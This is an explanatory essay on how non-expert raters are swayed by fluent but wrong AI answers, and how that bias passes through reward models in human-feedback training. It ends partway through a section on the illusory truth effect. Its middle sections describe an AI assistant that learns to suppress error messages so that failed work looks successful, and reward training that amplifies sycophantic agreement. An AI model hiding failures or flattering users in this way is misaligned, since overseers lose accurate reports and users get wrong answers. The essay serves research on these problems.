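# How easily non-experts are persuaded by AI answers, and what this does to human feedback data

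## Human feedback, its raters and what it means to be swayed

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human feedback. People called raters read a model's answers and say which are better, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers of the kind they prefer. Many raters judge answers on subjects they have never studied.

In an invented example, a patient taking lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. One answer says in two sentences that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with lisinopril, can harm the kidneys, so the patient should ask a pharmacist first, and that paracetamol is usually safer. The other has headings, a friendly opening, a dosing schedule and a neat but wrong explanation that the two drugs cannot interact because they act on different parts of the body. A pharmacist would see the error at once, but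 a rater without medical training sees one curt answer and one thorough one, and has a few minutes to choose. If the rater picks the thorough one, the dataset records it as better, with nothing to distinguish that choice from a pharmacist's considered judgement.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses raters' preferences between answers to change how a model writes. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Developers gather prompts, have the model write two or more answers to each, and show these to raters. Raters commonly use a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Before training, developers usually reduce the rating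 to a record of which answer was preferred. The label is therefore relative, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the others shown.

Often several people judge the same pair. The open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those lay far apart. This removes slips and stray opinions, but it does little about a mistake that most raters share and can make matters worse. If four of five raters like the neat explanation about ibuprofen, this method discards the rating from the fifth, who knew better, as an outlier. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers assess legal work, warns more generally that raters who agree may have converged on surface cues that track quality only loosely.

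Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, which is usually a language model altered to output a single number for any answer. They adjust it until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The data does not include the raters' reasons, so anything that tends to separate chosen from rejected answers, including headings and length, can affect the score. In the last step, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the pairs themselves, so they still depend on the raters' choices.

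### Who the raters are, and how long they have

Early raters were mostly crowdworkers, whom companies hire through online platforms without testing their knowledge of a subject. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers set values in their models, the raters for Anthropic's first RLHF work in 2022 were American workers from the platforms MTurk and Upwork. About 80% were aged 45 or under, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's education, but Anthropic did not filter them by any direct measure of label quality. In the same year, OpenAI screened applicants by how often they agreed with its own researchers, and tended to reject those who agreed less than 75% of the time, as Coyne (2026) recounts in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. This screening selects people who judge as the researchers do, so on a question about kidneys, for example, it helps only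 if the researchers know about kidneys.

Contractors who work through outsourcing firms get more training and longer instructions. Some are journalists. According to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, AI companies want them for what is in effect editorial work, judging whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured. A good editor can judge clarity on any subject but accuracy only on some. In December 2024, news outlets reported that Google had stopped letting contractors who rated its Gemini model skip prompts far outside their expertise, and had told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note. Google replied, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings help to measure its systems but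 don't directly affect its algorithms. In a broader survey of data workers that the American union CWA published, 87% said they regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training.

Credentialed experts are the most expensive raters, and developers hire more of them than they used to. The MultiPref dataset allows a direct comparison between experts and crowdworkers, because two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers labelled each pair of answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes this design and uses the dataset to study how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

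Ordinary users rate answers too, without pay. They press a thumbs-up button, choose between two replies that ChatGPT shows side by side, or vote on Arena, a public site that ranks models by such votes. Companies may train on these ratings or only use them to compare models. Users are unusual raters in that they often ask a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer. Whether someone counts as an expert also depends on the question, so a pharmacist is a non-expert when rating an answer about tax law.

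The time raters take or are given for each item varies more than fortyfold. Raters of feedback on short stories took a median of 82 seconds in *Help Me Write a Story* (2025). Contractors who graded Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Choosing between two long answers to a deliberately hard query took about seven minutes in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Yang and colleagues encouraged their lawyers to stay under 20 minutes per comparison. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation needed over an hour on average. Reading an answer takes a minute or two, but looking up whether two drugs interact, and whether the source is reliable,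 takes longer. A short time limit therefore pushes even conscientious raters towards judging what is visible on the page.

### What counts as being swayed

A rater is swayed when features of an answer that do not bear on its correctness change the rater's judgement. This is a claim about causes, so a rater's choice in a single case cannot establish it. An experimenter has to keep the claims the same and vary how they are presented. For example, one group of raters could see a false statement about ibuprofen in plain text, while another group sees the same statement with headings and a confident tone. If more people in the second group accept the statement, the presentation caused the difference.

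Learning from an answer is different from being swayed by it. Suppose the short answer had added that both drugs reduce the pressure with which the kidneys filter blood, and the rater had changed sides on reading this. That would be informative persuasion, which training should not remove. But the false explanation in the long answer looks the same to the rater, because it also offers a reason that would settle the question if it were true. It seems best to count this as sway when the rater cannot check the reason, because the rater is then responding to the presence of an explanation, which a wrong answer can include as easily as a right one. The border is not sharp, though. Relying on polish is sometimes reasonable too, since people who write carefully often check their facts, but polish stops being a fair clue when a machine can supply it without effort whatever the content.

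A difference of taste is not a case of sway either. Lambert's example is a choice between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, which has no correct answer. Some datasets are designed to record taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected choices from 3,603 people in five countries and told them to follow their own opinion instead of an external standard. Coyne offers a useful way to sort such cases by the rater's role. Raters may stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every answer. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have a say in how the system behaves because they represent the public. A rater who knows no pharmacology is not qualified to give evidence on drug interactions, but that ignorance hardly matters in a vote on how friendly a chatbot should be. Many rating tasks mix these roles. OpenAI's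 2022 instructions asked raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a single overall choice cannot show which of the three decided it.

Carelessness is the last behavior that can be mistaken for being swayed. A rater who clicks at random picks the polished wrong answer half the time, so over thousands of pairs these clicks roughly cancel out, whereas a swayed rater picks it more than half the time and biases the data toward it. In practice the two overlap, because a rater who skims has little to judge by except how polished an answer looks.

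### Whether ratings record preferences at all

A rating may not even have a settled judgement behind it for polish to distort. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has refined its ways of combining ratings without asking whether the ratings are preferences. They start from survey research of the 1960s, in which people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave close to random replies. From this and later work they derive four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer given only because someone asked, with no opinion behind it. A constructed preference is put together on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change from one day to another. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for instance when a rater misunderstands it. A genuine preference is stable over time and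 across wordings.

Their evidence comes from two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In 136 of the 683 cases where one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice, the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these, the exchange was identical word for word. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, they looked at three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the double ratings differed by more than 30 points. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

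These numbers support a weaker claim than the title suggests. The researchers picked the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the shares don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also sorted the cases partly by content, counting ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives no basis for a view. This builds part of the result into the method. The flipped verdicts show that the outcome depends on who stays in the pool, but not that those who stayed were closer to the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering yields a better reward model, and they grant that choices between clearly better and clearly worse answers probably rest on stable preferences. They reply to the objection that this is all inattention by noting that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content.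 That is a fair reply for the harm ratings but less convincing for "Hello", where the rater may not have cared.

A rater who always prefers the more confident answer, whatever it claims, would pass Ghafouri and colleagues' consistency test perfectly, so to detect sway, someone has to know which answer was right. They acknowledge that the test also can't catch raters who interpret a criterion in their own way and apply it consistently.

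### Counting wrong acceptances

Researchers can score raters against a gold label, the judgement they treat as the truth. Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a person judges to be right. This rate is misleading on its own because anyone can bring it to zero by rejecting every answer. Discrimination, which is how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones, corrects for this. Its simplest measure is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. In the following invented example, three people each judge 50 right and 50 wrong answers.

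| Rater | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False acceptance rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting non-expert | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% | 30 points |
| Suspicious non-expert | 25 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20% | 30 points |
| Expert | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20% | 60 points |

Judged on false acceptances alone, the suspicious non-expert looks as good as the expert, but this person can tell right from wrong no better than the trusting non-expert and only says "right" less often. A warning label that makes people warier could produce exactly this shift, and a study that reported only the drop in false acceptances from 60% to 20% would make the label look like a success. Psychologists often prefer a finer measure, d′ ("d-prime"), which allows for the fact that percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. It is about 1.0 for the trusting non-expert, 0.8 for the suspicious one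 and 1.7 for the expert, so the two non-experts are still close together and well below the expert.

When raters compare two answers, the nearest equivalent of a false acceptance is choosing a wrong answer over a right one. The gold label can also be unreliable. In *GDPval*, experts from the same occupation agreed on only 71% of comparisons, though some of the disagreement may reflect taste.

### Two questions, and the place of human ratings in 2026

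Whether people without subject knowledge are more easily swayed is a separate question from whether this damages the model that developers train on their ratings, though writers on the subject often slide from the first to the second. Suppose pharmacists were swayed by polished writing exactly as often as everyone else. Expertise would then offer no protection, and the ratings would still teach the model to favor polish. Or suppose non-experts were swayed far more often, but the polished answers in the dataset were right as often as the plain ones. The model would then learn to write smoothly but learn little about being correct, which would waste money more than it would create new errors. An experiment in which lay readers believe a wrong answer is therefore evidence only about the first question.

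How much the second matters depends on how far developers still rely on human ratings. According to Lambert's November 2026 edition, these are one signal among several. For mathematics and code, developers can reward answers that pass an automatic check, without a rater. Elsewhere, AI raters do much of the rating. A judgement from a leading model costs less than a cent, while one from a person costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Yet frontier companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and they do not disclose the exact mix they use. Ghafouri and colleagues regard human preferences as still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Judgements by people, or by AI raters in their place, are hardest to do without for answers like the ibuprofen advice, which is free prose with no answer key.

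Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. The claim about human labels is doubtful for questions that raters cannot check. If most non-experts lean towards the polished answer, their errors are in the same direction, so hiring more raters will not average them out.

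## The mathematics of how swayed ratings enter a reward model

Noise and bias in human labels have very different effects on a reward model, and a short formula is enough to show why.

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that a rater chooses answer A over answer B with this probability:

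P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns the gap between the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point for A gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Developers adjust the scores until these probabilities match the choices in their data. With enough comparisons, the gap settles at the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio of how often raters picked A to how often they picked B. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that labellers can reward confidence in a wrong answer. Because each answer has only one score, that reward becomes part of it.

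To follow what happens to a swayed choice, split the rater's judgement into quality q, which here means correctness, and fluency f:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a·Δq + b·Δf)

Δq is how much more correct A is than B, and Δf is how much more fluent it is. The weights a and b depend on the rater. We assume that an expert has a higher a and a lower b than a non-expert, and the experiments in later sections test this assumption.

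Analysts already fit this kind of formula to real votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang gave every model a strength and added terms for answer length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. *RSI Arena* (2026) fitted the same terms to its own votes and found a length weight of 0.17 in its first stage, too uncertain to rule out zero, and 0.39 in its second, compared with the 0.25 that Arena published in 2024. These regressions show that style and votes are correlated, but they can't measure a, because nobody checked which answers were right. Li and colleagues also warn that something like a worked explanation could make an answer both longer and better, in which case the length weight would partly reflect quality. For similar reasons, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of French votes, cautions against treating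 the strength left after correcting for style as pure skill.

### One pair, two kinds of rater

In this example with invented numbers, an expert and a non-expert each compare a plain right answer with a fluent wrong one, like the two replies about ibuprofen, with Δq = 1 and Δf = −1. The expert has a = 2 and b = 0.5, and the non-expert has a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. The expert's sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the expert picks the right answer 82% of the time. The non-expert's sum is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the non-expert picks it 27% of the time.

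| The pair | Expert picks the right answer | Non-expert picks it | Pool with 20% experts picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer plain, wrong answer fluent | 82% | 27% | 38% |
| Both equally fluent | 88% | 62% | 67% |
| Right answer fluent, wrong answer plain | 92% | 88% | 89% |

The two raters are hard to tell apart on the last kind of pair, so a developer who tested raters on such pairs would see little reason to pay for experts. On the first kind, raters choose the right answer most of the time only if experts make up more than about 42% of the pool.

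If raters choose the right answer 38% of the time, the log-odds are about −0.5, so the reward model scores the wrong answer half a point above the right one. Adding another thousand raters from the same pool would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), also using illustrative numbers, makes a similar argument about distressed raters, that a bias shared by a subgroup can remain after ratings are pooled and enter the learned reward.

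Different pools of raters can also produce the same choices. A rate of 38% could come from a pool with one expert for every four non-experts, or from identical raters who are all mildly misled. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of rater in a mixed pool, and that developers would need rankings of three or more answers to do so.

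### Why a majority vote can make things worse

The mathematical case for collecting several ratings per pair goes back to Condorcet. He proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches certainty. If that probability is below one half for each voter, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. For example, if non-experts each pick the right answer 27% of the time, the majority is right 18% of the time in groups of three and 13% in groups of five.

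If fluency has no pull on raters but their knowledge is still weak (a = 0.5, b = 0), a single rater is right 62% of the time, a majority of three 68%, a majority of five 72%, and a majority of 101 more than 99%. These errors are noise in Lambert's sense, and adding raters reduces them. For the swayed non-experts, voting makes the error worse. If developers keep only the majority label, the wrong answer's lead in the reward model grows from 1.0 points with single raters to about 1.5 with panels of three and nearly 2.0 with panels of five.

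These raters never confer, but they can still err together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that separate voters respond to common causes, such as the same misleading evidence. Here the common cause is the polished text that all the raters read. It has a large effect even when misleading pairs are rare. Suppose the right answer is the fluent one in nine pairs out of ten and the plain one in the tenth. A non-expert is then right 82% of the time. Panels of five are right 90% of the time, and larger panels do no better, because they get the nine ordinary pairs right and the tenth wrong. Condorcet's formula, applied to the 82% figure, would give 96% for panels of five and nearly 100% for large panels.

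*Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that, as the number of voters grows, the share of wrong majorities approaches the share of situations in which a typical voter is right less than half the time. The paper also gives an effective number of voters, n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between any two voters being right. This number measures how tightly vote shares cluster. In the example, γ is about 0.23, so by this measure even an unlimited crowd is equivalent to at most 4.4 independent raters.

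Measurements on AI raters suggest that correlated errors can make a majority vote much less accurate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority vote of nine language models was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items. Language models may share more blind spots than people do, so the gap may be smaller for human panels.

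### Pooling raters with hidden differences

Reward models usually receive no information about who made a choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's knowledge of pharmacology. They prove that if hidden context adds an independent random amount to the value a rater sees in each answer, with the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by the average value raters place on them. Sway violates this condition because the amount it adds depends on how polished the answer is. Even a perfect average of raters' values would include the value they place on polish.

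Without that condition, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. A Borda count can rank a wrong answer first even when most raters are experts. For example, the ibuprofen question might get three replies: one curt and right, one polished and wrong, and one rambling and wrong. Experts make up 60% of the raters and rank the replies in that order. The other 40% put the polished reply first, the rambling one second and the curt one last. The curt reply beats each rival by 60 to 40, so its average is 60%. The polished reply gets 40% against the curt one but 100% against the rambling one, so its average is 70%, and the reward model scores it highest. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social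 Choice* (2026) points out, a Borda count can fail to rank first an option that beats every other head to head. The 42% threshold above therefore holds only when those two answers are the only ones compared.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value of answers from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A comparison records which answer a rater preferred, but not how much the difference mattered. A pharmacist who rejects an answer because it might injure someone therefore counts no more than a layperson who prefers it because it is slightly nicer to read.

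They propose a reward model that predicts a range of values for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with nothing in the model's input to indicate which. In one version, the share of variation that the text could explain fell from 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate halves to 0.53 on the mixture, so the model's predictions did reflect the hidden difference. They then scored answers by the bottom of the predicted range. With another version of the method, this reduced how often the reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one from 25% to 13%, on prompts designed to elicit harm. A wide range could likewise flag questions on which experts and non-experts disagree. It would not show who was right, though, and if almost no experts rated the question, the range would be narrow and centred on the wrong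 value. Developers would still have to send such questions to people who know the subject.

### When fluency and correctness part

Favouring fluent answers does little harm as long as the fluent answer is usually the right one. Problems arise during optimisation, when developers train the language model to score highly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised form of this step, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(k·r), where r is the reward and k is the strength of optimisation. They prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(k·r) among the starting model's answers. The result applies to polish and error as well as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

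Suppose, as an invented example, only non-experts rated the data, so the reward is 0.5 for being right plus 1.5 for being fluent. On 90% of questions, half of the starting model's answers are right and fluent, and the rest are wrong and not fluent. On the other 10%, half are right but not fluent, and the rest are wrong but fluent.

| Optimisation strength k | Right on the nine ordinary questions | Right on the tenth | Right overall |
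|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 82% |
| 2 | 98% | 12% | 90% |
| 3 | over 99% | 5% | 90% |

Overall accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, so a developer who tracked only the average would count the training as a success. But on questions where the more fluent answer is wrong, the model now almost always gives that answer. Stronger optimisation can improve accuracy only slightly on the ordinary questions, while it continues to replace correct, plainly worded answers with fluent wrong ones on the others.

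The example leaves out the case where the model can also write a fluent, correct answer to the tenth question. That answer earns the highest reward, so strong optimisation will eventually favour it. The lasting damage is on questions where the model can't produce such an answer, either because it doesn't know the truth or because an honest reply is bound to sound hesitant.

Expert raters alone do not remove the problem. If every pair in the data compares a fluent, correct answer with a plain, wrong one, the experts' choices have log-odds of 2.5, and a reward model that scores only fluency, with a weight of 2.5, fits them perfectly. Only pairs in which fluency and correctness do not coincide can distinguish a model that rewards fluency from one that rewards correctness, and such pairs may be rare in data from a model that has had little optimisation.

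Shapira and colleagues tested their account on sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. They had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies got the higher average score. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the replies, because that person may share the misconception. Ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button are rating replies to their own questions. The experiment supports the mechanism but did not measure how strongly reward models favour polish.

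### Raters who see only part of the picture

A rater may also lack information that more care would not supply. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of what an AI did. The rater forms a belief about the rest, then chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule according to how good the outcome probably was. Standard training fits these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so the reward model learns how good an outcome looks to the rater.

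In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages. If it does so and the installation fails, the rater finds nothing about the failure in the log. A rater who assumes that the assistant skipped the installation will prefer this log to one full of errors, so training teaches the assistant to hide failures. This would not happen if the rater suspected strongly enough that errors had been hidden.

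The main theorem compares the AI behaviour that is truly best with the behaviour that looks best to the rater. Overestimation is the average amount by which the rater overrates outcomes, and underestimation is the average amount by which the rater underrates them. The apparent value of a behaviour minus its true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so this difference must grow. That can happen only if overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both. Lang and colleagues call the rise in overestimation deceptive inflation, a term that does not imply intent. They call the fall in underestimation overjustification, in which the AI gives up real value to make its good work visible. A right answer padded with references the user did not need would be a mild case of overjustification.

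The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The same events always produce the same record.
- Developers have unlimited comparisons from one rater with fixed values.
- The truly best behaviour is not also the best-looking one, and vice versa.
- The rater's beliefs do not adapt as the AI's behaviour changes.

Lang and colleagues note that apparent and true value would be equal if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI behaves. Similarly, a rater who learned that polish was no longer a sign of care could begin to discount it.

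Applying the theorem to non-experts takes an extra step, because they see the whole answer. One can treat the answer's correctness as the unseen part and assume that polish affects the rater's belief about it. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the rater firmly accepts or rejects each, overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two failures will occur, so it doesn't by itself imply that training will increase false acceptances.

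Lang and colleagues also find that developers who know exactly what the rater believes on seeing each record can sometimes correct for the rater's limits. Such a correction restored the best behaviour in three of four small simulations. In other cases, the rater's choices fit several different sets of values, and developers can't tell which is right even with more data. Where no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. Similarly, in the two-weight formula, a developer who knew a non-expert's b could subtract the effect of fluency and recover the weak signal in a = 0.5. If a is zero, the choices contain no information about correctness for a correction to recover.

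### Measuring discrimination apart from readiness to accept

The weights a and b belong to an invented rater. Many experiments show people one answer at a time and record whether they accept it, which calls for other measures. These come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of thing apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a standard guide to the formulas. When the task is to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, the two main measures are:

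d′ = z(hits) − z(false acceptances)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false acceptances)]

Hits are the share of right answers that a person accepts. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Discrimination is d′, and the response criterion is c, which is negative for people inclined to accept answers and positive for people inclined to reject them. In the earlier example of three people who judged 100 answers, the trusting non-expert has a criterion of about −0.8, the suspicious one +0.4 and the expert 0.

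Plain accuracy mixes the two measures. The University of Birmingham's course notes *Signal Detection Theory* compare two observers who are both right 80% of the time. The first has 80% hits and 20% false alarms (d′ = 1.68), and the second has 98% hits and 38% false alarms (d′ = 2.36). If they were judging AI answers, the second would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones but would accept nearly twice as many wrong answers.

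The best criterion depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore defines overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. People can also be too strict. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people could revise a judgement after seeing an AI's. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, so these people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also reluctant to take any. Most of the tasks were short classifications, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, where the advice contained no prose whose fluency could sway people.

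In a small experiment, someone may accept none of ten wrong answers, which gives a false acceptance rate of zero, for which z is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers, which turns 0 out of 10 into 0.5 out of 11, or about 5%.

Polish can affect either measure, depending on which answers have it. A reader might have a d′ of 1.0 for plain answers and the same for polished ones, but be more willing to accept any polished answer.

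| Which answers are polished | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| All | 93% | 69% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Only the right ones | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Only the wrong ones | 69% | 69% | 0 | −0.5 |

The reader's knowledge is the same in all four rows. The reader looks like an expert when only the right answers are polished, and looks like someone guessing when only the wrong ones are. An experiment therefore has to include right and wrong answers, each with and without polish, to separate the reader's knowledge from the effect of polish.

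## Psychology experiments on knowledge and persuasion

Psychologists were testing whether knowledge makes people harder to persuade decades before companies trained chatbots on human ratings. Their results are relevant to the assumption that experts give more weight to correctness and less to fluency than non-experts do. The evidence is stronger for the claim about fluency.

### Two routes to persuasion

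Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the early 1980s. "Elaboration" is their term for thinking through the arguments in a message. People who are motivated and able to do this take what the model calls the central route, and their opinion depends mostly on how good the arguments are. People who lack the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route and rely on cues that need little thought, such as who is speaking, how confident the speaker seems or how long the message is. Most judgements fall between these extremes.

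Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested how motivation affects persuasion. They played 145 students a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass an exam covering their whole subject. Half the students believed the exam might start the next year, and half believed it might start in ten years, after they had left. The recording gave either eight strong or eight weak arguments, supposedly from either a high-school class or a commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source. Students were assigned to the two groups at random, so a lack of personal stake was enough to make them rely more on cues such as the source's expertise.

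Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, studied how knowledge affects persuasion. They gave 120 students two minutes each to list facts about protecting the environment and things they had done about it, then sorted them into three groups by how much they listed. A week or two later, the students read an interview with someone who argued against environmental protection. His three arguments were strong or weak, and either short (about 70 to 85 words each) or long (about 160 words each). The long versions had more detail but made essentially the same points. The table gives the average opinion afterwards on a 15-point scale, where higher numbers mean less support for protection. The average beforehand was 2.2.

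| Students' knowledge | Strong, short | Strong, long | Weak, short | Weak, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.59 | 4.92 | 4.21 | 5.86 |
| High | 3.95 | 4.01 | 2.76 | 2.93 |

Longer arguments moved the low-knowledge students about 1.5 points further and the high-knowledge students about 0.1. Strong arguments moved the high-knowledge students about 1.1 points further than weak ones did, while the low-knowledge students, if anything, moved further for the weak ones. The two-weight formula assumes this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. Each combination had only 8 to 14 students, and the overall test of whether the effect of length differed between groups was not significant. Long lists may also reflect interest in the environment as much as knowledge of it.

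When Wood and colleagues asked how valid the arguments were, the low-knowledge students rated the strong ones well above the weak ones, by nearly as wide a margin as the high-knowledge students did, but the low-knowledge students' opinions did not reflect this difference. People can apparently notice that an argument is weak and still be persuaded by it, so a rating form that asks only for an overall choice may not record a weakness the rater noticed.

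### Irrelevant neuroscience

Chatbots often add scientific-sounding detail, and Weisberg and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of detail in 2008. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) describe and repeat the study in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Participants read about a psychological finding and a good or poor explanation of it, then rated how satisfying the explanation was from −3 to +3. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The poor one just restated the finding by saying that people judge their own knowledge better than that of others. Some participants saw these explanations with an added remark that brain scans link the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which doesn't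 explain it.

Weisberg and colleagues ran the study with 81 novices, 22 students from a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to poor ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made poor explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts. The experts also found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

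Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found the effect on laypeople to be mild but reliable. Several studies have shown that the added length of the explanations does not account for it. In Väth and colleagues' own online experiment, 430 people rated up to four explanations each. The participants had six levels of expertise, from no high-school diploma to lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among the less expert.

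However, expertise did not clearly help people tell good explanations from poor ones. Across all levels of expertise, good explanations averaged 0.89 and poor ones 0.20 on a seven-point scale. This small gap did not grow significantly with expertise. In the two-weight formula, expertise lowered b but did not detectably raise a. Only 84 participants had a doctorate or a post in a relevant field, so the experiment could have missed a difference. An earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues found a much wider gap among experts, with averages of 1.53 and −0.66. The choice of example also matters. When Väth and colleagues gave a single item to 887 biology and biochemistry students over the years, the neuroscience lowered ratings of the good explanation and barely changed those of the poor one.

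Most of these experiments had people rate one explanation at a time, whereas AI raters usually compare two answers. *Idea Technology and Ideology* summarises a later series in which Weisberg and colleagues asked people to choose between a good and a poor explanation. People generally chose the good one, except when only the poor one contained neuroscience. The two replies about ibuprofen differ in a similar way, because only the wrong one looks thorough.

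### When knowledge fails to protect

People tend to judge a statement truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021) point out in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that ease and truth often go together in daily life, so the habit is reasonable. In their experiments, participants' belief in trivia statements kept rising as they saw them up to 27 times. The effect appears in people aged 5 to 80 and with headlines, rumours and marketing claims, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*.

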